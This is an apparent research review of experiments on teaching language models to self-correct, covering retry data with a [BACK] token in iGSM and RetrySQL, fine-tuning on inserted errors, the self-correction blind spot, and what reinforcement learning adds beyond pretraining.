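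> Define Dance Studio's Messenger Backpack as [BACK]. Define Film Studio's Backpack as [BACK]. Define Film Studio's Messenger Backpack as k; so k = 9. Define Film Studio's School Daypack as T; so T = 3 × k = 3 × 9 = 4. Define Dance Studio's Messenger Backpack as [BACK]. Define Film Studio's Backpack as e; so e = k + T = 9 + 4 = 13. Define Dance Studio's Messenger Backpack as R; so R = 15 + e = 15 + 13 = 5. Answer: 5.

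The text contains no wrong numbers, and the step after the last [BACK] is the one the solution would have contained anyway. A model can learn from such text to abandon a premature step, but it gets no practice in finding and replacing a wrong value, as the solution about Bruno's pens does with 42.

Ye and colleagues trained a twelve-layer version of GPT-2 on error-free solutions and on retry data with rates of up to 0.5. At four of the rates, they also trained models with loss masking. The loss that training minimises is normally a sum over all tokens, and masking gives each token a weight m that is either 1 or 0:

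loss = − Σ mₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t. The weight is 0 for the tokens of a wrong step, such as "Define Film Studio's Backpack as" when [BACK] follows it, and 1 for all other tokens, including [BACK]. A masked model therefore learns to cancel a wrong step already in the text, but is never trained to write one. All arms had the same number of training tokens.

### Accuracy at each retry rate

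The table shows the percentage of solutions that were fully correct. The first two columns of results cover the hardest problems in each version of iGSM, with the question placed after the problem text. The averages cover 30 types of test problem.

| Retry rate | 23 operations (iGSM-med) | 32 operations (iGSM-hard) | Average | Average with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (error-free) | 77.7 | 84.0 | 91.8 | – |
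| 0.05 | 83.9 | 86.9 | 93.3 | 93.1 |
| 0.1 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 | 91.7 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| 0.4 | 90.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | – |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 97.5 | 97.7 |

On problems with 23 operations, a retry rate of 0.5 raised accuracy from 77.7% to 93.6%. The result was nearly the same when the question came before the problem text, with accuracy rising from 78.3% to 94.5%. Accuracy on re-asked questions also rose, from 91.6% to 96.3% in iGSM-med with the question last.

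Every arm had only two seeds per version of the data, and Ye and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied, so a difference as small as that between 96.2 and 96.4 means little. The overall trend is much better supported, because each row of the table is based on eight separately trained models, two for each of four versions of iGSM, and the six unmasked averages rise in exactly the order of the retry rates. If the rate had no effect, every order would be equally likely, and this one would have a probability of 1 in 720.

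The experiment is therefore good evidence that retry data raises accuracy on this task, though the models were small. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) calls the result promising but notes that Ye and colleagues verified it only at 124 million parameters.

### Why the models rarely repeat the errors

The models wrote few wrong steps in their correct solutions, even though their training data contained many. At a retry rate of 0.2, a twelve-sentence training solution contains an average of three wrong steps. Models trained at this rate used [BACK] fewer than 0.3 times per correct solution, even on long problems and without masking.

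The explanation is that the errors are spread across many quantities. Suppose two quantities are ready and eight are not. At a retry rate of 0.2, each ready quantity comes next in 40% of cases and each of the others in only 2.5%. At a rate of 0.5, these figures are still 25% and 6.25%. A model that always picks the most probable continuation will therefore pick a ready quantity, even though it has accurately learned the error rate in its training data. If it sampled in proportion to the probabilities, it would write wrong steps about as often as they appear in the training solutions.

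In practice, models choose one token at a time, and several wrong names can begin with the same word. The probabilities of those names add up at that word, which may be why the unmasked models trained at a rate of 0.5 still used [BACK] two to four times per problem. Masking reduced this number.

Masking changed average accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. Individual results differed by as much as 5.4 points, but in both directions, and two seeds are too few to interpret these differences. Ye and colleagues conclude that masking is generally unnecessary. Their conclusion probably depends on the errors being random, because any particular wrong step is then unlikely and the next problem contains different ones.

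A model's own errors are different because they are steps to which it already assigns high probability. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) trains a model to continue correctly from its own faulty solutions, and masks the faulty part so that training doesn't reinforce it. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) gives some reason for this precaution. It repeatedly trained models on their own answers without correcting them. The models' accuracy on the examples they had answered wrongly fell from round to round, although they still generalised well as long as wrong examples did not dominate the data.

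### Retry data after error-free pretraining

Ye and colleagues also trained models on retry data after pretraining them on error-free solutions. They tried both LoRA, at ranks from 4 to 256, and continued pretraining. A higher LoRA rank allows a larger change to the model, while continued pretraining updates every weight. The table shows average accuracy at a retry rate of 0.2.

| Training | Without masking | With masking |
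|---|---|---|
| Error-free pretraining only | 91.8 | – |
| Error-free, then LoRA of rank 4 | 85.2 | 90.5 |
| Error-free, then LoRA of rank 32 | 90.5 | 92.3 |
| Error-free, then LoRA of rank 128 | 92.1 | 92.9 |
| Error-free, then LoRA of rank 256 | 91.8 | 92.7 |
| Error-free, then continued pretraining | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Retry pretraining | 96.2 | 96.3 |

LoRA lowered accuracy at small ranks and barely raised it at large ones. A lack of data cannot explain this, because the LoRA runs used as many tokens as pretraining did on iGSM-med and half as many on iGSM-hard. Masking made a clear difference at rank 4, perhaps because such a small update could not teach the model to imitate random errors without harming something else.

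Ye and colleagues conclude from these results that error correction is very different from error-free reasoning, that a model can't acquire it through LoRA, and that retry data belongs in pretraining. They regard rank 256 as almost equivalent to full fine-tuning. But they applied LoRA only to the embeddings and the attention layers' query and value matrices. Those two matrices hold about a sixth of the weights in a standard GPT-2 layer. The feed-forward layers, which hold two thirds, stayed frozen at every rank. Error correction may require changes to the feed-forward layers, in which case a small update there could be enough. A LoRA run that included them would test this.

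Models can still learn from retry data after error-free pretraining. Continued pretraining on retry data reached 96.9%, slightly above the 96.2% from retry pretraining, but the continued models trained on twice as many tokens. When Ye and colleagues pretrained on retry data alone for equally long, the results were about the same. The order of the data therefore seems to matter little if all the weights can change and there is plenty of retry data. How much is enough remains unknown, because they did not vary the amount. This matters in practice because developers usually fine-tune on far less text than they use in pretraining. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, fine-tuned existing models on inserted errors and found no significant improvement.

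### Mistakes taken from later steps

Outside iGSM, there is usually no dependency graph to show which steps are premature, so Ye and colleagues tried two kinds of fake mistake that can be generated without one. The first names a quantity from a random later step of the same solution. The second names any quantity in the problem that the solution has not yet computed, whether or not the answer requires it. The table compares average accuracy without masking.

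| Retry rate | True mistakes | From later steps | Any quantity not yet computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 95.5 | 92.6 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 74.6 | 88.9 |

At low retry rates, mistakes from later steps worked about as well as true ones. At 0.5, they made the model far worse than one trained on no mistakes, probably because some of the cancelled steps were valid. Suppose the film studio problem gives both k and T as plain numbers, half of the training solutions begin with k and half with T, and the program draws fake mistakes from the three steps that follow the first. At a retry rate of 0.1, the program then cancels about 4% of the valid k's that it places at the start. This rises to 8% at 0.2 and 25% at 0.5. With true mistakes, the program never cancels a valid step, because it only cancels quantities that are not ready.

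The masked models still collapsed, averaging 73.1% at 0.5, even though they were trained only to cancel the fake mistakes and not to write them. Their collapse fits the explanation that they learned to cancel valid steps, but that explanation does not account for why the third kind of mistake helped so little at low rates.

### A follow-up with database queries

In *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) trained OpenCoder, a programming model with 1.5 billion parameters, to turn questions into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. They took 9,135 questions with correct queries from the BIRD benchmark and had GPT-4o write out the steps for building each query. They then inserted fake mistakes, taken from later steps, and continued OpenCoder's pretraining on the result. They scored each query the model wrote by how closely the rows it returned matched those from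 the reference query.

Accuracy was 54.7% after training on error-free steps and 58.7% at a retry rate of 0.2. All five rates from 0.1 to 0.5 gave better results than error-free training when the program inserted at most one mistake before each step, but a rate of 0.5 reduced accuracy to 48.6% when it could insert several. Allowing several mistakes at this rate doubles the expected number of fake mistakes per step, from 0.5 to 1. Accuracy therefore fell under nearly the same conditions as in iGSM, though the task was very different and the model was twelve times as large.

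The gain of 4 points is less certain. All the models trained for five passes over the same questions, so those given longer solutions also trained on more tokens. Raczkowska and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.1 points, but these measure variation between repeated answers from one trained model, not between training runs. Variation between runs may be large. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 43.3% at a retry rate of 0.3 and 34.6% at 0.4, although the two datasets differ little.

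They also conclude that LoRA cannot teach a model to use retry data. Their LoRA models reached at most 50.1%, but they compare this with 54.7% from training all the weights on error-free data. LoRA might do just as badly when trained on error-free data, in which case the retry data would not be the problem.

In *RetrySQL*, as in iGSM, the special token [BACK] cancels only the current step. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) changes what the token does. It trains a model to recognise both when and where to step back, then uses this ability in a search over possible solutions. A gain from such a method reflects both the data and the search, so it is harder to attribute to training.

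### Correction or better first choices

Retry data could raise accuracy in two ways. The model might start as many premature steps as before but cancel them in time, or the cancelled steps might teach it to recognise which quantities are not ready, so that it starts fewer premature steps. The difference in accuracy between the arms cannot be used to distinguish these two cases.

Ye and colleagues favour the explanation that the model learns to correct its errors. Regenerating the steps flagged by a probe added only about 2 points, while retry data added 14 or more, and they infer from this that correction is a separate skill. But better first choices would also produce a much larger gain than regeneration does, since a model that rarely starts a premature step has little need to detect one.

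Correction could explain the improvement even if models rarely retry. Models trained at a retry rate of 0.2 solved 91.6% of problems with 23 operations, compared with 77.7% for models trained on error-free data. If the whole gain came from correction, about 15% of the correct solutions (14 of every 91.6) would have to depend on a cancelled step. An average of 0.3 retries per correct solution would be enough for that, but an average well below 0.15 would not, so the exact average is worth reporting.

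A model can retry often without correcting any errors. At a retry rate of 0.5, masked and unmasked models were about equally accurate, although the unmasked ones cancelled more steps. Many of the additional cancelled steps probably just imitated the training data. In one sample output in *RetrySQL*, the model has to count the customers who paid in euros and had a monthly consumption above 1,000. It starts and cancels the final step, which selects the count, three times before writing the conditions that must come first. The final query is correct, but the model hardly learns from the mistake while generating it.

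Problem difficulty confounds comparisons between solutions with retries and solutions without them, because a difficult problem makes both a retry and a wrong answer more likely. Ye and colleagues found that models retried more often in their wrong solutions, but this does not show that retrying is harmful or useless. A study of web text would have the same confounder.

The results with fake mistakes support both interpretations. At a rate of 0.1, fake mistakes helped as much as true ones, even though some of the "corrections" only replaced one valid step with another. Both kinds of data contain information about the order of steps, and Ye and colleagues say that the fake mistakes encourage a model not to skip steps, which amounts to better planning. On the other hand, the collapse at a rate of 0.5, even with masking, suggests that what a model learns about [BACK] does affect its solutions,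 so learning to cancel the right steps might rescue some solutions that would otherwise fail.

Raczkowska and colleagues tested whether the extra tokens merely act as data augmentation, adding variety to the training examples, by measuring the probabilities their model assigned to its own tokens near each [BACK]. Probabilities were lower before [BACK] than after it, which they interpret as uncertainty during a mistake and confidence after the correction. But the mistakes in the training data are random, unlike the steps that follow them, so any model that had learned this text well would show the same pattern, whether or not the retries made its queries more accurate.

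Fine-tuning gives better evidence on where such gains come from. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used solutions in which a reasoning model reaches the right answer and then keeps checking it. They made six datasets of 28 million tokens each by cutting the solutions off after the first appearance of an answer, after the second, and so on up to the sixth. They fine-tuned one Llama and one Qwen model on each dataset. Models trained on the longest solutions scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the shortest. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from a more accurate first answer and only 0.3 from later changes to that answer.

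In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues varied the share of training solutions that change a wrong answer into a right one, from none to all. The probability that a right answer followed a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no upward trend, although it should have risen if such examples teach correction.

These results make it plausible that retry data also works by improving first attempts, but they do not prove it. Kang and colleagues looked for changes to complete answers. In iGSM, a model cancels a step long before it reaches an answer, so their method would have attributed the whole effect of retry data to a better first answer. They also fine-tuned models whose earlier training was unknown, while Ye and colleagues trained theirs from scratch.

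Retry data makes training solutions longer, which could explain some of the accuracy gain but probably not all of it. At a retry rate of 0.5, training solutions might be 1.4 times as long as error-free ones, and practice with longer text could help on problems longer than any in training. But accuracy also rose on re-asked questions, which often have shorter solutions. The placebo described earlier, in which [BACK] interrupts correct steps that the solution then repeats, would help to measure the effect of length.

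### Forbidding the model to cancel a step

An experimenter could separate correction from better first choices by setting the probability of [BACK] to zero while a retry-trained model writes its solutions. The model then has to finish every step it starts. A premature step makes the solution wrong, as it does for a model trained on error-free data, so accuracy under the ban shows how often the model makes no such mistake to begin with. This divides the gain into two parts:

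A(retry) − A(error-free) = [A(banned) − A(error-free)] + [A(retry) − A(banned)]

The accuracy gain that remains when cancelling is banned comes from better first choices, and the rest comes from cancelling. Suppose accuracy is 78% after error-free training and 92% after retry training. If the retry-trained model scores 90% under the ban, 12 of the 14 points come from better first choices. If it scores 79%, 13 points come from cancelling.

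The ban could also push accuracy below 78%. A model that can cancel a step without penalty may start steps it would otherwise avoid, especially if it was trained to write them. At 60%, the formula would give −18 points for first choices and +32 for cancelling. The model would then depend on cancelling mostly to undo errors that the retry data had caused. Masked models are therefore better to test, since they were never trained to write wrong steps. The test should also use the single most probable continuation in every arm, so that random sampling does not add extra attempts.

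*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) includes a similar comparison, in which a separate verifier decided when a model should delete part of its text and try again. When the model had to complete the same partial texts without going back, its accuracy was much lower. This shows that going back helps once the verifier has flagged a text. The comparison does not measure how much a model's own use of [BACK] contributes to its overall accuracy, because the verifier made the decisions and the test covered only flagged texts.

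The ban can be applied to models that are already trained, so it requires almost no compute beyond the original experiment. The same question could also be tested by training a new model on correct solutions, each followed by a list of the quantities that were not ready at particular points, chosen with the same random choices as the retry data. This model would get the same information about readiness but no practice in cancelling a step. If it matched the accuracy of the retry-trained models, with an equal number of tokens and enough seeds to measure the variation, then the gain would not require learning to correct errors. If its accuracy stayed near 78%, the information alone would not be enough, and the model would need to see the errors within the solution.

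## Why fine-tuning studies of self-correction disagree

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a model on corrections, so most fine-tune an existing model on a much smaller dataset. Two such studies tested their fine-tuned models on different errors, and their results seem to contradict each other. Wu, Kapur and colleagues found that fine-tuning on inserted errors did little for self-correction, while Tsui found in *Self-Correction Bench* that about 5,000 examples removed most of a common failure to self-correct. But both studies found that fine-tuning worked when they tested the models on inserted errors.

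### Training on inserted errors

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, on two tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers step by step and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. For each model and task, they trained one version on correct solutions only and another on a mix in which 80% of the solutions were correct and 20% contained one to four inserted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They masked the wrong steps. In their example, 1234 × 5678, the solution contains the wrong sum 9872 + 86,380 = 106,252, followed by the "Ah!" sentence and the right sum, 96,252.

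This mix averages 0.5 errors per solution. A multiplication takes seven steps, so there is about one error for every 14 correct steps, equivalent to a retry rate of about 0.07. On iGSM, a retry rate of 0.05 raised accuracy on the 23-operation problems by 6 points. The low error rate alone is therefore unlikely to explain a failure, although the iGSM models were trained on far more text.

On multiplication, training with errors raised accuracy by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained about 10 points and Gemma gained nothing. With 1,000 test problems, a difference of 10 points is too large to come from the choice of questions, but each condition had only one training run, so some of the difference could be variation between runs.

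Correcting errors could raise the multiplication scores only slightly. After training on correct solutions, Llama solved only 2% of the problems. Its wrong solutions probably contained several errors each, so fixing one would not have made the answer right. Qwen solved 92%, so it could gain at most 8 points, and correcting 40% of the errors behind its failures would add only about 3. A model can therefore correct many of its errors and still gain little accuracy.

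Wu and colleagues also measured that ability directly. They cut solutions off just after the first wrong step and had the model trained with errors continue them. They counted an error as recognised if the next step flagged a mistake, and as corrected if the step after that was right. Some of the wrong steps came from the program that had inserted the training errors. Others came from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions, and served as the model's own errors.

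| Model and task | Outcome | Inserted errors | Own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

The errors in the last column are not strictly the model's own, because a version trained with inserted errors may make different mistakes from one trained without them. The test also misses any correction that comes after the next two steps. On Sudoku, it may count some harmless moves as errors. The puzzles can be solved by filling only cells with a single possible digit, so the test counted a move in any other cell as wrong, even if the digit turned out to be right.

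Better first choices probably account for much of Qwen's gain on Sudoku, as they did in Kang and colleagues' experiments. The table also suggests that correction was not the main source. Even if Qwen had previously failed every puzzle because of a single error, correcting 8% of those errors would have added only 8 points, and it gained about 10.

### Why own errors are harder to correct

The drop may have occurred because the program inserted the wrong kinds of error. Wu and colleagues tested this on multiplication. They collected 100 faulty solutions from each model and had the program generate 10,000 errors at the first wrong step in each. The model's exact error appeared at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama.

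This is a lenient standard, since an error that the program generates only once in 10,000 tries still has a 63% chance of appearing. A stricter measure is the probability that the program generates the exact error, which for Qwen was above 15% in 70% of cases. The program therefore imitated Qwen's multiplication errors well, yet Qwen's correction rate still fell from 99% to 40%. The Sudoku errors had no such check, and a mismatch between the inserted errors and the model's own may explain part of the much larger drop there.

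The program inserted errors at random steps, most of which a fairly accurate model can do. The model's own errors occur at steps it finds hard, and the program did not imitate this. Suppose a model always gets the easy 95% of steps right and gets the hard 5% wrong nine times out of ten. It recognises every error and tries to correct it by redoing the step. If errors are inserted at random, it corrects 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 95.5% of them. It corrects only 10% of its own errors, because they all occur at hard steps. The model has the same skill in both tests, and the errors could even be identical in kind.

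The model would also recognise fewer of its own errors if it checks a step by redoing it, because it would often repeat the mistake and miss it. Wu and colleagues included Sudoku partly because a move is easier to check than to find, but Qwen recognised even fewer of its own errors on Sudoku.

On multiplication, Qwen recognised 78% of its own errors and corrected 40%, so in 38 of every 100 cases it announced a mistake but did not fix it. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen repeated the same wrong step in 25% of its failed corrections, which is at most 15 of those 38 cases, although they say that models almost always repeat the step in such cases. Sampling with more randomness, which should make a different second attempt more likely, did not significantly change Qwen's correction rate.

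Wu and colleagues conclude that the errors in fine-tuning data must closely match the model's own, and suggest that this is why reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own output, works better. An experimenter could test whether the hard steps are the real problem by inserting a different wrong value where the model made its own error. If the model corrected few of these errors, the difficulty of the step would explain much of the drop. If it corrected nearly all of them, the obstacle would be the value the model itself had chosen. The check on multiplication already produced suitable errors, so this test would require no new training.

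Inserted errors and a model's own errors are both useful for studying correction. An experimenter can insert the same mistake in the same place for every model, but a good score on inserted errors may only show that a model can fix mistakes it would not have made. A model's own errors are the ones that matter when people use it, but they differ between models and come from the problems that are hardest for each model. A study that uses both kinds should compare them at the same steps.

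### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui used inserted errors because he wanted to separate a model's ability to correct an error from its tendency to do so. His blind spot is the relative loss of accuracy when the same wrong answer, which the model did not write, is in its reply instead of the user's message:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

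One of the three test sets, GSM8K-SC, consists of 1,313 school word problems with faulty solutions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached the right answer for 65.2% of them when the faulty solution was in the user's message and for 1.9% when it was in the model's own reply, so its blind spot was 1 − 1.9/65.2 = 0.971. A blind spot of 0 would mean the position made no difference. The 64.5% average over the 14 models is 0.645 on this scale.

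Tsui then fine-tuned this Llama model with LoRA on 5,306 solutions written by a reasoning model, many of which contain corrections. The table shows accuracy on all three test sets before and after fine-tuning. SCLI5 contains 286 very easy questions, and PRM800K-SC contains 448 harder mathematics problems.

| Test set | Error in user's message | Error in reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 0.829 → 0.088 |
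| GSM8K-SC | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 0.971 → 0.347 |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 0.889 → 0.212 |

The average 76.0% reduction in the blind spot reflects a real improvement, since the model corrected many more errors in its own replies on every test set. But the blind spot is a ratio that also shrinks when accuracy on errors in the user's message falls, as it did on two of the sets. If that accuracy had stayed at 65.2% on GSM8K-SC, the blind spot would have ended at 0.443 instead of 0.347. Studies that use this measure should therefore report both accuracies.

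Appending "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. On GSM8K-SC, it raised the 14 models' average accuracy from 18.3% to 79.6% when the error was in the reply, not far below the 88.1% they reached when the error was in the user's message.

Every test item contains an error, so the score doesn't penalise a model for changing right answers. In SCLI5, 142 of the questions ask which of two items is larger or smaller, and a model can get all of them right by switching its answer. Wu and colleagues also did not penalise unnecessary corrections as long as the rewritten step was right. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction* (2025) reports that asking models to correct themselves can make them waver even on simple factual questions. A test of correction should therefore include right answers and count how often the model changes them.

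Tsui also took errors that three small models had made and failed to catch, and placed them in the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct corrected 9.9% on one collection of mathematics problems, and 12.4% after Tsui left out the two hardest groups. These problems differ from those in GSM8K-SC, but both figures are far below 65.2%. The gap suggests that these models often miss their own errors because they can't solve the problem, and less often because of a blind spot. As Tsui acknowledges, the 64.5% is therefore not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in normal use.

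### Whether missing corrections cause the blind spot

Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data that contains few corrections. Words such as "wait" and "however" are rare in the ordinary datasets he examined, where 95% of the examples contain at most one. He presents the LoRA result as causal evidence for this explanation, but it shows only that adding corrections reduces the blind spot, not that a shortage of them caused it.

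Other treatments also reduce the blind spot. When Tsui shifted Llama's activations towards their values when the error is in the user's message, accuracy on GSM8K-SC rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random shift of the same size had no effect. Appending "Wait" worked even better than the targeted shift but hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work in a different way. If such different treatments all help, the success of any one of them is weak evidence about what causes the blind spot.

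Tsui's comparisons support a narrower claim, that the corrections themselves helped. Extra practice in mathematics is unlikely to explain the improvement, because more than 98% of the 5,306 examples came from other subjects after he limited their length, which excluded most of the mathematical ones. He also fine-tuned on the same data without the error-correction content, and concluded that this content accounts for a large share of the reduction in the blind spot. The exact share is hard to measure because, as he notes, the remaining solutions still rule out wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which resembles correcting a mistake. Both fine-tuning runs started from a model that already had the blind spot, so neither can show how it arose.

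Another of Tsui's comparisons comes closer to testing whether corrections in the training data reduce blind spots. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both come from the same pretrained model. DeepSeek fine-tuned the first on reasoning solutions that include corrections, and its blind spots are much smaller than the second's, at 0.49, 0.134 and 0.005 on the three test sets. But the two developers' training also differed in subject, quantity and method, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference.

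The Qwen3 models are a problem for the simplest version of Tsui's explanation. Each can answer directly or use a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length first, and the weights are the same in both modes. The table shows average accuracy when the error is in the reply.

| Model | Direct mode | Direct mode with "Wait" | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
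| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

These models learned to correct errors in thinking mode, so a general shortage of corrections in their training cannot explain why they rarely do so in direct mode. Tsui suggests that the chat template leads the model to treat the two modes as separate kinds of text. If so, it matters whether the training data contained corrections in the format used for the test, which a count over the whole dataset would not show.

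A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of a pretrained model that has had no earlier fine-tuning, one on ordinary answers and the other on the same number of tokens, with corrections in some of the answers. If only the first copy developed a blind spot, the lack of corrections would be a cause. The experimenter should also test the model before any fine-tuning, using plain labels to mark the two speakers. If the blind spot were already there, fine-tuning could not have created it. Its origin is still under study, including in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026).

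### Installing a skill or bringing one out

Fine-tuning could teach a model to correct errors, or it could lead the model to apply an existing ability where it previously did not. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct corrected 65.2% of the GSM8K-SC errors in a user's message before Tsui fine-tuned it, so his 5,306 examples may only have taught it to do the same in its own replies.

Wu and colleagues may have had to teach their models self-correction from scratch. Their models were smaller, and they report that the versions trained only on correct solutions could not correct errors. This evidence is weak, because they counted a correction only after the words "Ah! I made a mistake", which those versions had never learned to write. Those versions might have corrected some errors in other words, or training only on correct solutions might have suppressed an ability they once had. On iGSM, where pretraining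 had included no corrections, LoRA on retry data barely helped, which also fits the idea that teaching a model a new skill is harder than bringing out one it already has.

Experiments without any fine-tuning show that many models can already correct some inserted errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model inserted an error, and the original model continued. Llama 3.3 70B still solved 43.1% of GSM8K problems, down from 96.4% without an error, and the much smaller Command R7B solved 10.8%, down from 88.0%. Neither was marketed as a reasoning model. The paper acknowledges that the inserted errors may have been easier to notice than the models' own.

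The same experiment shows that correction can depend heavily on the surrounding text. QwQ 32B Preview, a reasoning model, solved 66.4% of the GSM8K problems when the error was in a solution it had begun itself, but only 24.0% when another model had written the beginning. It usually checks its work, but often didn't after text in an unfamiliar style. DeepSeek-R1 scored nearly the same in both cases, 89.3% and 87.0%, so not all reasoning models depend on style in this way.

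The amount of data needed may also help distinguish the two explanations. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that fine-tuning enables self-correction when there is a lot of training data, and that nobody had explored fine-tuning on small datasets. Tsui has since reported large gains from 5,306 examples, and *Understanding the Dark Side* found that fine-tuning on a few samples reduced the failures it identified. A few samples are unlikely to teach a model a new skill, but they could change when it uses a skill it already has.

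A plausible hypothesis is therefore that a small amount of fine-tuning can bring out an ability to correct errors that a model gained in earlier training, but can't create that ability. The hypothesis also holds that a model that corrects inserted errors may not correct its own. Both studies fit this hypothesis. The fine-tuned models in Wu and colleagues' study also did very well on many inserted errors, and Tsui tested his fine-tuned model only on inserted errors. A first check could measure how many of its own errors Tsui's model corrects. If it corrected most of them, the claim that success on inserted errors may not carry over would be wrong, at least for that model.

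The first part requires control over pretraining. An experimenter could pretrain one group of models on a synthetic corpus with corrections (P₁) and another on the same number of tokens without any (P₀). The corrections should replace wrong values with right ones, since iGSM's retry data only cancels steps. All models would then train on correct solutions until neither group corrected itself unprompted. Finally, the experimenter would fine-tune one copy of each model on 5,000 solutions with corrections (F₁) and another on 5,000 solutions of equal length without them (F₀). If C is the share of errors that a model corrects, the quantity of interest is:

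[C(P₁, F₁) − C(P₁, F₀)] − [C(P₀, F₁) − C(P₀, F₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of the fine-tuning corrections on models that had seen corrections in pretraining, and the second is their effect on models that had not. Suppose C rises from 5% to 50% in the first group and from 5% to 10% in the second. The result is 45 − 5 = 40 points, which would mean that fine-tuning mostly brings out what pretraining supplied. If C rose by 45 points in both groups, the result would be zero, and pretraining on corrections would not be necessary. The second group might still have learned to correct errors from indirect evidence. The experimenter could check this before fine-tuning by testing whether the models in that group can correct an error that the text attributes to someone else.

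Repeating the final stage with 500 and 50,000 examples would show whether the second group catches up with more data. Each condition needs several pretraining seeds, not just repeated fine-tuning of one model. The experimenter should also calculate C separately for each model's own errors and for a common set of inserted errors, because pretraining on corrections may prevent the easier mistakes. The first group's remaining errors would then be harder to correct, and comparing the groups only on their own errors would underestimate the first group's skill.

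## Separating what pretraining supplied from what reinforcement learning added

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new skills or brings out ones it already has. Wu, Kapur and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning teaches self-correction better than inserted errors do, because the model trains on its own output. But a model can be rewarded for a successful correction only if it writes one, so reinforcement learning has to start from something the model already does at least occasionally. The dispute is about how far beyond that it can take the model.

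The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate over what reinforcement learning adds fundamental and unresolved. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), they found that base models (models before reinforcement learning) often catch up with the trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem. But Yuan and colleagues, also in 2025, reported that reinforcement learning taught models to combine functions in ways the base model could not handle.

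*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the first view. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token. When the base model sampled 64 answers to each of them, it solved all 29 at least once.

This shows that the base model could already solve these problems, but Qwen's pretraining data is undisclosed. If that data included thousands of similar problems, the result is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning does on unfamiliar ones. Findings that reinforcement learning adds new abilities have the same weakness, because a problem that seems unfamiliar may resemble many in the pretraining data.

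### What pass@128 measures

Researchers compare pass@1 with pass@k for a large k, often 128, to tell whether reinforcement learning added a new ability or made an existing one more reliable. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, then pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Success rate on one try | Chance of success in 128 tries |
|---|---|
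| 0.01% | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 12% |
| 2% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% |

Suppose reinforcement learning raises the success rate per attempt from 2% to 50%. Pass@1 rises by 48 points but pass@128 by only 8, because the base model usually found the answer within 128 tries. An increase from 0.01% to 2% adds only 2 points to pass@1 but 91 to pass@128. A large gain in pass@128 therefore means that very rare successes have become much more common, but it does not show that they were impossible before. *Primitives and Paths* warns against treating pass rates at large k as a perfect measure of what a base model can do.

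Guessing also inflates pass@128. A model that picked iGSM answers at random would score 99.7%, so a test that allows this many tries should check the solution's steps as well as its final answer.

### Controlling all three stages

Zhang and colleagues, who added such a check to GSM-Infinite, controlled the data for pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning, and removed exact duplicates across the stages. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with op 2 to 10, where op, as they define it, is the number of arrows in a problem's graph. They then trained copies of the same base model with reinforcement learning on about 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: op 7 to 10, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20.

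| Test problems | Pass@128 before reinforcement learning | Effect of reinforcement learning on pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| op 2–10 (covered in pretraining) | Near 100% | No gain from any of the four ranges |
| op 11–14 (just beyond) | Above zero | Gain after training on op 11–14 |
| op 15–20 (far beyond) | Near zero | Gain after training on op 11–14 |

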